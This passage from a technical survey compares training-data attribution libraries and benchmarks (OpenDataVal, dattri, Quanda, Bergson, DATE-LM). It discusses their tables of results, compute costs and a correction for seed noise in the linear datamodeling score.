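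The library includes eleven valuation methods and nine datasets. Six of the datasets are tables of numbers. The other three contain text or images, which pretrained networks first convert into lists of features. In the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 1,000 training examples and repeated each experiment 50 times. They used four tasks: finding wrong labels, finding inputs with added noise, removing the most valuable examples first, and adding the least valuable first. In the last two, a good method should produce low accuracy. This is how some of the methods compared with random values:

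| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy inputs | Removing the best first | Adding the worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | Much better | Better | No better | Much better |
| Data Shapley | Better | Better | Much better | Much better |
| AME | No better | No better | Much better | Better |
| LAVA | No better | Much better | Better | Better |
| Influence function | No better | No better | Better | Better |
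| Leave-one-out | No better | No better | Better | Better |

Data-OOB trains many models on random resamples of the data and scores an example by how well the models that did not train on it predict its label. This probably explains both its best and its worst result, since a wrong label disagrees with the other data and gets a low score, while an easy example with many near-copies gets a high score even though removing it changes almost nothing. Leave-one-out values probably failed to find wrong labels because deleting one example in 1,000 seldom changes any held-out prediction.

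On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, with 20% of the labels wrong, Data-OOB had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the next best method and 0.29 for random values. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so computing it requires deciding which examples to flag as mislabeled. Jiang and colleagues clustered the values into two groups and flagged the lower one. Clustering splits random values roughly in half, which gives a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.29. Flagging every example would give 0.33, so a method can beat the random baseline slightly just by flagging more examples, although this can't explain a score of 0.65.

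### Scoring single answers with dattri and Quanda

Deng, Li and colleagues released dattri in 2024. It covers influence functions with several approximations of the Hessian, TracIn, TRAK and representer points, a method that writes the output of a network's last layer as a sum of contributions from training examples. It leaves out Data Shapley and similar methods because they need extensive retraining. The library's three tests are label-noise detection, the correlation with LOO effects and the LDS. Deng and colleagues ran them on six combinations of model and dataset, covering image classification, text generation and music generation. TRAK did best in most settings, and influence functions did well on linear models. The result for influence functions agrees with the earlier LOO results, where they were most accurate when training had a single best fit.

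OpenDataVal's influence function found wrong labels no better than random values, although its model was linear too. This is little evidence against the formula with gradients and a Hessian, because the two libraries use the name "influence function" for different calculations. Jiang and colleagues classify OpenDataVal's version as a gradient method, but they also list it among the methods that train many models, and they set the number of models to 1,000. It explains validation accuracy, not the output on a query.

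Quanda comes from Fraunhofer HHI and other institutes in Berlin and Potsdam, and mostly uses existing attribution code. Its *Explainer Wrappers* page lists interfaces to several implementations, including the original TRAK code, the EK-FAC library Kronfluence and ten methods from dattri. A tester can therefore run the original TRAK and dattri's version on the same benchmark and see whether their results agree.

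The documentation lists eleven metrics, including the LDS, the class tests, the randomization test, the count of distinct top examples, label-noise detection, two tests with planted causes and three fact-tracing measures. It also lists 33 ready-made benchmarks, each pairing a metric with a dataset and a trained model. Of these, 24 use images, six use BERT on QNLI and three use GPT-2. The image models are LeNet on MNIST, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on AWA2, a collection of animal photographs.

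According to the guide to interpreting these metrics, a higher count of distinct top examples is better, but a random ranking would have had a higher count than RelatIF on CIFAR-10. The label-noise score is the area under the curve of wrong labels found against examples inspected. If 30% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect ranking has to go through 30% of the data to find them all, so the best possible area is 0.85.

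Quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial* describes a planted-cause benchmark in which some MNIST zeros have a small white box in a fixed place, and the network has learned to classify digits with the box as zeros. The metric checks whether the boxed training digits rank above the others when the query also has a box. Since only zeros carry the box in training, a search for white boxes would pass without using the network. Adding boxed training digits from other classes could expose such a search, as harmless look-alikes exposed representation similarity in the "Review Set" experiment.

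Bareeva and colleagues demonstrated the library by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 on an altered version of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They drew a yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate images, merged the cat breeds into one class and the dog breeds into another, and labeled 200 panda sketches as basketballs. For the label-noise test, they mislabeled 30% of the images in a second copy of the data. They compared representer points, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK with random scores.

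They plot the results without a table of numbers and warn against reading too much into them. TRAK used one network instead of several, and influence functions and TracIn used only the last layer. The comparison also left out the LDS. It demonstrates the software but is weak evidence about which method is best.

### What 100 downloaded networks can measure

A tester using Quanda's LDS benchmarks can skip most of the training. According to Quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* page, each benchmark downloads the main model and 100 models trained on random subsets. The library can store the 100 models' outputs on the queries and reuse them for every attribution method.

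With one model per subset, the target is noisier than in the protocol of Park and colleagues, who averaged five. Suppose the expected margin on the dog varies across subsets with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the seed adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even a perfect prediction of the expected margin would then have a Pearson correlation of only

0.3/√(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.51

with the measured margins. Averaging five models per subset would raise this to 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.5²/5) = 0.80. The noise lowers the scores of all methods that predict the average network, so their order may survive, but their scores are not comparable with those from the original protocol.

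If a developer tunes a method's settings on the same 100 subsets used to report its LDS, the reported LDS will tend to be too high. The developer could instead tune on 50 subsets and report the LDS on the other 50. OpenDataVal's leaderboard guards against this kind of tuning better by not telling participants which labels in its datasets are wrong.

### Validation for language models

The research group EleutherAI and independent collaborators published the Bergson paper in June 2026, though some of them had used the library in research from 2025. Bergson has the strongest methods of the four libraries. It includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, and it also supports EK-FAC, TRAK and simple gradient comparisons. In the GPT-2 test with 400 retrained models, the Pearson correlations were 0.979 for MAGIC, 0.431 for SOURCE, 0.295 for EK-FAC and 0.206 for TrackStar,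 and the methods ranked in the same order by LDS.

Bergson's training code is deterministic. It removes an example by multiplying its loss by zero, which leaves the data order and the other examples in each batch unchanged. This suits MAGIC, which predicts the result of one particular training run rather than the average over seeds.

For models too large to retrain hundreds of times, Bergson includes a synthetic dataset of facts, a program for generating more, and a test of whether a method retrieves the training text that logically entails the queried fact. The test scores methods by MRR and recall@k. Like FTRACE, it tests for entailment rather than influence.

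Quirke and colleagues also ran one removal test on a larger, seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered its pretraining data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly about hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on the model's performance on a biosecurity exam. Retraining without the highest-ranked 10% of tokens raised the exam loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for retraining without a random 10%.

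Random deletion is a weak control because it leaves most of the text on every topic in place. A stricter control would remove the same number of tokens, but choose them with a text search for the exam's subject matter. The experiment tested no other attribution method, so it shows that MAGIC beats random deletion at this scale but not that it beats EK-FAC or BM25.

### Comparing the four, and what they leave out

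| | OpenDataVal | dattri | Quanda | Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 | 2026 |
| What a score explains | Overall accuracy | Output on a query | Output on a query | Output on one or more queries |
| Methods | Eleven for data valuation | Influence functions, TracIn, representer points, TRAK | Wrappers for other libraries, including dattri | MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC, TrackStar, TRAK |
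| Tests | Wrong labels, noisy inputs, removal, addition | Wrong labels, LOO correlation, LDS | LDS, sanity checks, planted causes, fact tracing | LDS, fact tracing |
| Main models | Logistic regression | Linear models up to GPT-2 | Small image networks, BERT, GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| Main comparison | Data-OOB has an F1 of 0.65, random values 0.29 | TRAK best in most settings | Demonstration on Tiny ImageNet | MAGIC has an LDS of 0.983, TrackStar 0.184 |

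Quanda's benchmarks are the easiest to rerun because the reader can download the trained models, including the subset models for the LDS. The reader still has to compute the attribution scores, typically the most demanding step according to the tutorial. OpenDataVal needs a lot of retraining, but fitting logistic regression to 1,000 examples takes little compute. Quirke and colleagues note that dattri has a packaged benchmark suite and Bergson does not, so repeating Bergson's LDS results means fine-tuning GPT-2 another 400 times.

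The results of a rerun also depend on the software version. In May 2026, Quanda's package page offered release 0.0.2 and listed seven benchmarks, all on MNIST. Two months later, its documentation listed 33. Quanda's developers ask users to note the release they used. dattri has also grown, and the comparison by Quirke and colleagues lists RelatIF, LoGra and a version of the Shapley value for nearest-neighbour classifiers among dattri's methods.

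Running a method on a large model is now much easier than testing it on one. On a single machine with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues, who develop Bergson, could compute dot products of gradients for models with up to 72 billion parameters in Bergson, 32 billion in Kronfluence and 1.5 billion in dattri. For EK-FAC, the limits were 14 billion in both Bergson and Kronfluence and 0.77 billion in dattri. The LDS results in these libraries come from small image networks, BERT and models of about GPT-2's size (124 million parameters), so a high score there is only indirect evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

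Removing each query's top-ranked training examples and retraining is not among the three metrics in dattri's 2024 paper or the metrics Quanda lists. This test is hard to include in a library because every new ranking needs its own retrained models. OpenDataVal's removal task avoids the problem by using logistic regression and a single ranking for all held-out examples.

BM25 is also missing from Quanda's list of wrappers and Bergson's table of methods, although it beat the gradient methods on several fact-tracing tests. Someone who runs only the built-in methods could choose one that performs worse than a text search. The newer suite *DATE-LM* compares attribution methods with simpler baselines, and its public leaderboard covers training-data selection, toxicity and bias filtering, and factual attribution.

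## DATE-LM and downstream tasks as evidence

*DATE-LM* tests attribution methods by how well their scores help language model developers build a better training set, remove unsafe examples, or find the training data behind a false claim.

One reason to use such downstream tests is that retraining tests take a lot of compute, with even the LDS requiring hundreds of training runs. *DATE-LM* also argues that retraining tests are insufficient because they don't measure how useful the scores are for a particular task. Someone cleaning a dataset may not care whether a method predicts the loss on random halves of the data, as long as it ranks the toxic examples highest. On this view, attribution matters only if using the scores gives a better result than working without them.

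All three tasks follow the same steps:

1. The tester takes a pool of training examples and a small reference set that represents the behavior of interest. The reference examples serve as the queries.
2. The attribution method scores every example in the pool against the reference set.
3. A fixed rule, the same for every method, turns the scores into a subset of the pool.
4. The tester either trains a model on the subset and measures its performance, or compares the subset with a list of known answers.

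### Choosing text for pretraining

*DATE-LM* repeats only a short final stage of pretraining, because pretraining a model from scratch for every method would take too much compute. It starts from two checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on web text, saved after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Each method selects 100,000 documents from a pool of one million, using passages from the word-prediction test LAMBADA as the reference set. *DATE-LM* then trains the model on the selected documents for 200 steps with a falling learning rate and evaluates it on seven question-answering tests.

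Simply taking the highest-scoring documents could give a very uniform subset. The selection rule therefore adds random noise to the scores before taking the top 100,000, and a temperature setting controls how much. The compute column in this table covers selection and training together, relative to training alone:

| Method | Compute | Average accuracy, 10,000 steps | Average accuracy, 30,000 steps |
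|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1× | 46.73 | 49.83 |
| BM25 | 1× | 47.49 | 50.26 |
| Representation similarity | 4.3× | 47.54 | 50.23 |
| Grad-Cos | 11× | 47.56 | 50.26 |
| MATES | 1.13× | 47.76 | 50.13 |
| EDU | 1.07× | 47.73 | 50.63 |

MATES trains a small BERT model to predict how much one training step on a document would change the loss on the reference set. EDU is a classifier that rates a document's educational value. It uses neither the model nor the reference set, yet it came within 0.03 points of the best score at 10,000 steps and had the best score at 30,000.

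Every method beat random selection by 0.3 to 1.0 points, and repeating a run with another seed changed the average by at most 0.1, so the lead is probably real. The comparison slightly favors the methods, though, because the table shows each at the best of four temperatures. At very high or low temperatures, some attribution methods did worse than random selection.

BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accounted for 62% to 73% of each method's advantage over random selection at 10,000 steps. The model trained on random documents scored 52% on it, close to guessing, so a small change in a model's tendency to answer "yes" could produce much of the difference.

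*DATE-LM* also tried replacing MATES's predictions with direct measurements, taking one training step on each document and recording the change in the reference loss. This reached 50.36 at 30,000 steps, above every method in the table except EDU, a classifier that doesn't estimate influence. More accurate estimates of this change would not close the gap with EDU, because a document's one-step effect on LAMBADA differs from its value for the seven tests.

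### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

In the second version of the selection task, each method picks 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 instructions and responses, using a few examples of a target test as the reference set. There is no added noise, only the top scores. The tester fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on the selection and measures accuracy on the target test:

| Method | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (math) | BBH (reasoning) |
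|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three draws | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

RDS+ is a form of representation similarity that averages the model's internal states over all tokens instead of using only the last token's. LESS rescales gradients the way the optimizer does, then compares them by cosine similarity. Neither gradient method, LESS or Grad-Cos, beat the random average on any of the three tests. Grad-Cos scored below the worst of the three random draws on MMLU and GSM8K.

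The three random draws differed by 1.0 to 1.5 points on each test, so most gaps in the table are too small to interpret. But RDS+ beat all three draws on MMLU and BBH.

### Finding unsafe examples among benign ones

In the filtering task, the tester mixes unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chat exchanges, fine-tunes a model on the mixture, and ranks the examples with each method, which should put the unsafe ones first. The three versions use 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response and 70 from JailbreakBench. The reference set contains 10 to 30 other unsafe examples from the same source.

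A harder setting adds between 66 and 121 safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as a request for something harmful followed by a refusal. Developers often include such refusals to make a model safer, so a filter that deletes them could do harm. These are the AUPRCs averaged over the three sources, where a random ranking would score about 0.008:

| Method | Model | Standard setting | With safe look-alikes |
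|---|---|---|---|
| Wildguard | – | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | – | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation | – | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Representation similarity | Pythia-1B | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| Representation similarity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC | Pythia-1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |

Wildguard and Llama-Guard are language models fine-tuned to recognize unsafe content. The look-alikes hardly changed their scores, while every attribution method in the table lost between a quarter and a half of its score. Wildguard may have an advantage on XSTest-response, because the same paper introduced both.

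In the standard setting on JailbreakBench, all five gradient methods found the unsafe examples almost perfectly for the two one-billion-parameter models, with AUPRCs of at least 0.999. Adding the look-alikes cut these scores to between 0.37 and 0.60. The methods seem to have matched the very regular structure of JailbreakBench examples instead of their unsafe content.

Some scores rose instead. On ToxicChat with Pythia, Grad-Cos's AUPRC went from 0.106 to 0.362 when the look-alikes were added to the pool. Adding safe examples to a fixed ranking cannot raise its AUPRC, so the attribution scores must have changed, presumably because the model had trained on a different mixture. Results on this task therefore depend on the fine-tuned model as well as the attribution method.

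The reference set contains unsafe responses from the datasets, not the model's own. In another experiment, which used the model's own unsafe responses as queries, no gradient method exceeded 0.007 on XSTest-response or JailbreakBench, which is about chance. *DATE-LM* attributes this to noisy gradients and keeps the dataset responses because they make comparisons between methods more stable. That is sensible for a filtering benchmark, but it means that the high scores come from matching training examples to others from the same source and don't show that the methods can explain what the model itself wrote.

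*DATE-LM* then tested whether filtering makes a model safer. It removed each method's 30 top-ranked examples, fine-tuned the model again, and had GPT-4o rate its responses to unsafe prompts from 1 to 5. Removing LESS's selection left the smallest share of worst-rated responses of any method in all nine combinations of model and source. With Llama-3.1-8B and XSTest-response, that share was 86% with all the unsafe examples included, 72% after removing LESS's top 30, 80% after removing representation similarity's top 30, and 62% for a model trained only on benign data.

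This result is surprising, because on that combination representation similarity had found the unsafe examples almost perfectly (an AUPRC of 0.999, compared with 0.615 for LESS). LESS may have picked the examples that did the most damage, including some without an unsafe label, but the measurements are also noisy. On JailbreakBench with the same model, removing representation similarity's top 30 raised the share of worst-rated responses from 60% to 74%, although nearly all of the removed examples must have been unsafe. *DATE-LM* averages over five rounds of generating responses but doesn't mention repeating the fine-tuning, so one unusual training run could account for a large difference.

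### Tracing altered facts

Text search did best on earlier fact-tracing benchmarks such as FTRACE, and *DATE-LM* tries to remove its advantage by changing the facts. Its introduction describes paraphrasing, but the procedure it gives replaces names:

1. choose 20 entities, such as Italy, Microsoft and the piano, and collect short factual statements whose answer is one of them;
2. in half of the training statements for each entity, replace the answer with the same wrong one, so that Italy becomes Canada and the piano becomes the guitar;
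3. add 3,000 unrelated facts, for a pool of 5,473 examples, and fine-tune the model;
4. ask about held-out facts, and keep as queries only those that the model answers with the altered entity five times out of five;
5. check how high each method ranks the altered training examples.

For example, one altered statement places the origin of the cheese caciocavallo in Canada. If the model then claims that the Italian chocolate maker Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, an attribution method should trace that claim to examples like the one about the cheese. Such examples train the model to say "Canada" where the answer is Italy, without stating the claim about Ferrero.

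In the last column of this table, the tester removed each method's top ten examples per entity, retrained Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how many of the queries still got the altered answer:

| Method | Recall@50 | MRR | Altered answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.826 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.625 | 0.965 | 20.2% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.226 | 0.303 | 32.5% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.626 | 0.970 | 1.0% |
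| LESS | 0.491 | 0.991 | 23.0% |

The results in *DATE-LM* only partly support its conclusion that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines on this task. On Pythia, the five gradient methods had recall between 0.465 and 0.500, compared with 0.376 for representation similarity and 0.305 for BM25, but BM25's MRR of 0.771 was as high as that of most gradient methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-Dot scored below BM25 on both measures, and representation similarity tied with Grad-Cos.

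A useful control would return every training example whose answer exactly matches the query's. Some altered entities, such as "FIFA" in place of "NATO", are probably rare as true answers in the pool, so this control could find many of the sources.

The removal check supports Grad-Cos most clearly. Its recall was the same as that of representation similarity, but removing its top examples nearly eliminated the altered answers, while removing those of representation similarity left a fifth. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. *DATE-LM* selected only queries that got the altered answer before the removal. Each replacement appears in about 60 altered examples, so deleting ten leaves most of them, yet the altered answers fell to a third or less for every method. Part of this fall probably comes from retraining itself, as with the 50 FTRACE facts that a second model only partly reproduced.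 *DATE-LM* doesn't report results for retraining with nothing removed, which would show how much.

It also repeated the check on its 285 FTRACE facts, where LESS had a Recall@50 of 0.036 with Llama-3.1-8B and BM25 had 0.866. After retraining without the top ten examples from LESS, the model answered 29.3% of the queries correctly, compared with 39.3% after retraining without those from BM25. As in the experiments by Park and colleagues, removing the list with fewer labelled sources reduced accuracy more.

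### No overall winner, and few new entries

A different kind of method did best on each task:

- a quality classifier on pretraining selection at 30,000 steps;
- a form of representation similarity on fine-tuning selection;
- a safety classifier on filtering with look-alikes;
- usually gradient cosine methods on altered facts.

*DATE-LM* concludes that no method dominates and that simple baselines are sometimes enough. Cosine similarity usually beat dot products on both filtering and factual attribution, which fits the earlier finding that dot products favor examples with large gradients.

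The public leaderboard has added little to these results. In a copy from 2 July 2026, DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* list only methods from the original paper, apart from a row called "test" with 0.3 for every score. The leaderboard averages nine pretraining tests instead of the paper's seven and gives slightly different scores for MATES. Its order differs from the paper's only at 10,000 steps, where MATES is fourth instead of first and representation similarity leads with 46.00, 0.02 points ahead of Grad-Cos. Because two extra tests can reorder the ranking, it is weak evidence of which method is better.

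Newer results exist outside the leaderboard. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, train a small text encoder to imitate a language model's gradient similarities, so that scoring an example takes one pass through the encoder. Their queries and models come from *DATE-LM*'s filtering and factual tasks, with Pythia-1B as the model to explain:

| Method | AUPRC on XSTest-response with look-alikes | Time (seconds) | Recall@50 on altered facts | Time (seconds) |
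|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.292 | – | 0.349 | – |
| The encoder before training | 0.544 | 126 | 0.279 | 8 |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 126 | 0.460 | 7 |
| LESS | 0.659 | 4,801 | 0.499 | 2,607 |

Training the encoder took another 247 seconds for the first task and 462 for the second. Influcoder came close to LESS in much less time, although its performance drops sharply on kinds of data that were not in its training set. On the filtering task, even the untrained encoder, which uses no information from Pythia, beat representation similarity computed from Pythia's own activations (0.544 to 0.404).

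The two papers also report different scores for the same methods. On XSTest-response with look-alikes and Pythia-1B, *DATE-LM* reports 0.580 for representation similarity and 0.392 for DataInf, while Kachler and colleagues report 0.404 and 0.152. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between methods, so it's unsafe to compare a new method's score with one copied from an earlier paper.

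### What a good result can come from

Downstream tasks judge attribution scores by the results of acting on them, but those results also depend on the rule that turns scores into a subset. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) used influence scores to choose fine-tuning examples from a pool that contained math problems (GSM8K) and general instructions (Dolly). The 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all math problems, with prompts of 30 to 66 tokens. Of all the methods, training on these examples gave the lowest training loss but also the lowest GSM8K test accuracy, 0.263 against 0.389 for random selection. Stratified selection, which controls how much comes from each part of the pool, beat random selection on every seed.

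Selecting only the top 1,000 makes the influence scores look worse than useless, while the stratified version makes them look good. *DATE-LM* reduces this problem by applying the same selection rule to every method within each task, but a shared rule can still suit some scores better than others. Grad-Cos beat random selection in pretraining, where the rule added noise, and lost to it in fine-tuning, where the rule took only the top scores. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

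Noise in the final training run is another obstacle. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* reports that retraining on identical selections changed GSM8K accuracy by up to 8.9 points, with a standard deviation of 4.25 points. In that setup, a difference of one or two points between single runs would not be meaningful.

An attribution method can also do well on downstream tasks by detecting generic data quality. EDU would select the same documents for any model, and Wildguard would flag the same chats. If an attribution method happens to give high scores to clean, informative text, it will do well at data selection without having measured how any document affected the model. A method that predicts causal effects poorly can therefore still be a useful filter, as the untrained networks of Zhang and colleagues were for mislabeled images.

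Conversely, accurate scores may not help with the task. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) shows that, without further assumptions about how performance depends on the training set, choosing data by Shapley value can be no better than choosing at random. Selection requires the best set of a given size, but two copies of an excellent document can each have a high Shapley value even though the second adds nothing once the first is included. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) examines when the method does work, and cites evidence that it does well on pools that mix good and noisy data, where the task is mostly to find the bad examples.

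Li and colleagues, who planted the "Review Set" rule, add that a method can fail a downstream task because it estimates something other than what the task measures. A developer selecting data for MMLU cares about accuracy, but most methods estimate how a small change in a training example's weight affects the loss. Li and colleagues argue that testers should call a disagreement an error only if the method and the reference define influence in the same way. A low downstream score could mean that the method's estimate is bad, or that the estimate is accurate but measures the wrong thing for the task. For similar reasons, *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) describes task-specific metrics as giving "only … a partial picture" of attribution quality.

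*DsDm* (2024) provides the strongest evidence for a link between how well an attribution method predicts and how useful it is. It uses datamodels to predict how the choice of pretraining data will affect the trained model's performance, and selects data accordingly. Its 1.3-billion-parameter models matched models trained with twice the compute on randomly selected data, while the other selection methods it tested did no better than random. The attribution scores probably helped because they estimate almost exactly the quantity that the developer wants to improve.

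### Charging for the scores

A selection method also has to be worth the compute it uses. Scoring a pool with gradients takes a forward and a backward pass on every example, about as much compute as one epoch of training on the whole pool. *DATE-LM*'s figure for Grad-Cos is 11× the compute of training on the subset alone, because selecting a tenth of the pool means processing ten times as much text as the model will train on, and then training on the tenth. If the developer plans to train for only one epoch, gradient selection can be worthwhile only if the subset gives a better model than the whole pool, or if the scores are used for several runs.

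Experiments support this calculation. *Chasing Random* (2024) found that selecting instruction data can take more resources than fine-tuning on all of it, for marginal gains. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), LESS and LoGra selected better subsets than text similarity did, but the selection took longer than training on the full data.

*DATE-LM*'s pretraining results allow a rough comparison at equal compute. The ten extra units of compute that Grad-Cos used would have been enough for 2,000 more training steps. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the model trained on random data gained 3.1 points, or about 0.3 for every 2,000 steps, and probably more at the start. Grad-Cos led BM25 by 0.07 points at 10,000 steps and tied with it at 30,000. A developer who chose documents with BM25 and used the saved compute for further training would probably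 have had the better model.

Developers of selection methods try to reduce the computation needed by making selection faster or by reusing its results. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) computes full gradients for only 4,096 examples and uses a lighter calculation for the rest. It reports selection 2.9 to 3.5 times faster than more compute-intensive baselines, with better results on three of four models. *ICONS* (2025) argues that gradients for a vision-language training set need computing only once, after which each new target task can reuse them and later developers can train on the smaller dataset. Its selected 60% of the data gave a better model than the full set, so with enough reuse the savings in training would offset the initial computation.

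In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose the compute comparison as a standard for the whole field. They argue that developers should judge attribution by its value for pretraining decisions, compared with simpler selectors given the same total compute. The total includes indexing, scoring, trial runs and training, so if attribution uses a thousand GPU hours to discover something, the baselines get a thousand too.

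Matlin and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between what an example did in the past and what it would do next. A textbook chapter that taught a model fractions may no longer help now that the model knows fractions, while a chapter on algebra that contributed nothing early on may have become useful. A ranking of documents by influence therefore applies only to the run that produced it. Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to find a property that the influential documents share, building a selector for that property that needs little compute, and testing the selector on a new corpus. They accept that their position fails if such selectors don't beat ones based on perplexity (how surprising a text is to a model) or trained classifiers at equal total compute.

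Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they examine one by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who traced toxicity in a 160-million-parameter model with EK-FAC. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. After separating these and penalizing only about 2% of the tokens during training, Coalson and colleagues reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge this result but note that nobody has tested the selected property on a different corpus, or compared it with a simple toxicity classifier while accounting for the compute EK-FAC uses.

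The matched-cost requirement is a good test of the claim that attribution improves pretraining, and *DATE-LM*'s results suggest that current gradient methods would often fail it. It is a weaker test of attribution itself, because it evaluates the scores together with a researcher's interpretation of them and the selector built on that interpretation. The selector can succeed even if the scores are wrong, and it can fail because the researcher misinterpreted them. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a successful change to the data doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. They recommend checking the attribution estimates against retrained small models, so their approach still needs the counterfactual tests that downstream evaluation was supposed to replace.

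The standard also doesn't apply to people asking about past training. An auditor looking for the documents that planted a backdoor, or a writer who wants to know whether a model learned from her book, has no training run to improve, so neither would benefit from a selector that beats perplexity at equal compute.

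## The cost of retraining for language models and cheaper substitutes

Checking attribution scores against retrained models is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. The standard LDS evaluation on CIFAR-10 uses 100 random subsets with five seeds each, for a total of 500 training runs. Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on half of the dataset in 17 seconds on one A100 GPU, so 500 runs would take about 2.4 GPU-hours.

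Chang and colleagues trained the largest model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which has eight billion parameters, on two passes over C4, a corpus of web text with 160 billion tokens. Two passes over a random half of C4 would take half the compute, so 500 such runs would take as much compute as 250 complete pretraining runs.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives 1.5 × 10²² operations for one training run. An A100 that sustains 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about half its peak, would need about 28,000 hours. The whole evaluation would take about seven million GPU-hours, three million times as many as on CIFAR-10. The model in this example is also much smaller than today's largest.

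Researchers have responded by getting more information out of each retraining run and by replacing pretraining runs with something smaller.

### Seed noise lowers the score

Averaging only a few seeds per subset leaves noise in the LDS target, which lowers even a perfect method's score by an amount that Vary and colleagues calculate.

Let σ_F² be the variance of the expected output across subsets, which is the signal that a method should predict. Let σ_ε² be the variance that the seed adds to a single run, and let λ = σ_ε²/σ_F². Averaging R seeds per subset reduces the noise variance to σ_ε²/R. The noise is independent of the method's predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs, but it raises the variance of the outputs from σ_F² to σ_F²(1 + λ/R). A Pearson correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, so

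observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904. Adding more subsets does not remove it, so with five seeds per subset the score still settles at the lower value.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three common test settings. The last three columns apply the formula to a method whose true Pearson correlation is 0.50:

| Setting | Median λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
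|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

For CIFAR-10 with five seeds, 1 + 3.43/5 = 1.686, its square root is 1.30, and 0.50/1.30 = 0.39. The standard protocol therefore understates this method's accuracy by almost a quarter on CIFAR-10 but by very little on the two text tasks. Much of the difference probably arises because the CIFAR-10 networks start from random parameters, while every BERT or GPT-2 run starts from the same pretrained model. The GPT-2 seed changes only the data order and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), so the noise in pretraining a language model from scratch could be larger than the GPT-2 figure.

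Seed noise also distorts comparisons between datasets. TRAK's published LDS was 0.271 on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI. If the median ratios apply to those experiments, the scores without seed noise would be about 0.35 and 0.42, so noise would account for about half of the difference between the published scores.

### Measuring the noise and subtracting it

A tester can reduce the noise by training more models on each subset, but with a fixed number of runs this leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from as few as two seeds and remove its contribution. Their Algorithm 1 works like this for one query:

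1. Train R models with different seeds on each of M subsets, where R is at least 2, and record the output of each.
2. For each subset, compute the average output and the variance between seeds.
3. Average those variances over all subsets to estimate σ_ε².
4. Compute the variance of the average outputs across subsets, and subtract σ_ε²/R to estimate σ_F².
5. Compute the covariance between the method's predictions and the average outputs.
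6. Divide the covariance by the standard deviation of the predictions and by σ_F, and limit the result to the range from −1 to 1.

If either variance in the last step is zero or negative, the algorithm returns 0.

Suppose the dog's margin has a variance of 0.25 between seeds, and a tester trains two models per subset. The two-model average margin has a variance of 0.215 across subsets. Seed noise contributes 0.25/2 = 0.125 of that, which leaves a signal variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3. If the method's predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and a covariance of 0.15 with the average margins, the uncorrected correlation is 0.15/√0.215 = 0.32, and the corrected correlation is 0.15/0.3 = 0.50.

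The correction needs at least two seeds per subset, because seed noise can't be separated from the effect of the data with only one run. Quanda's LDS benchmarks download one model per subset, so they can't use the correction.

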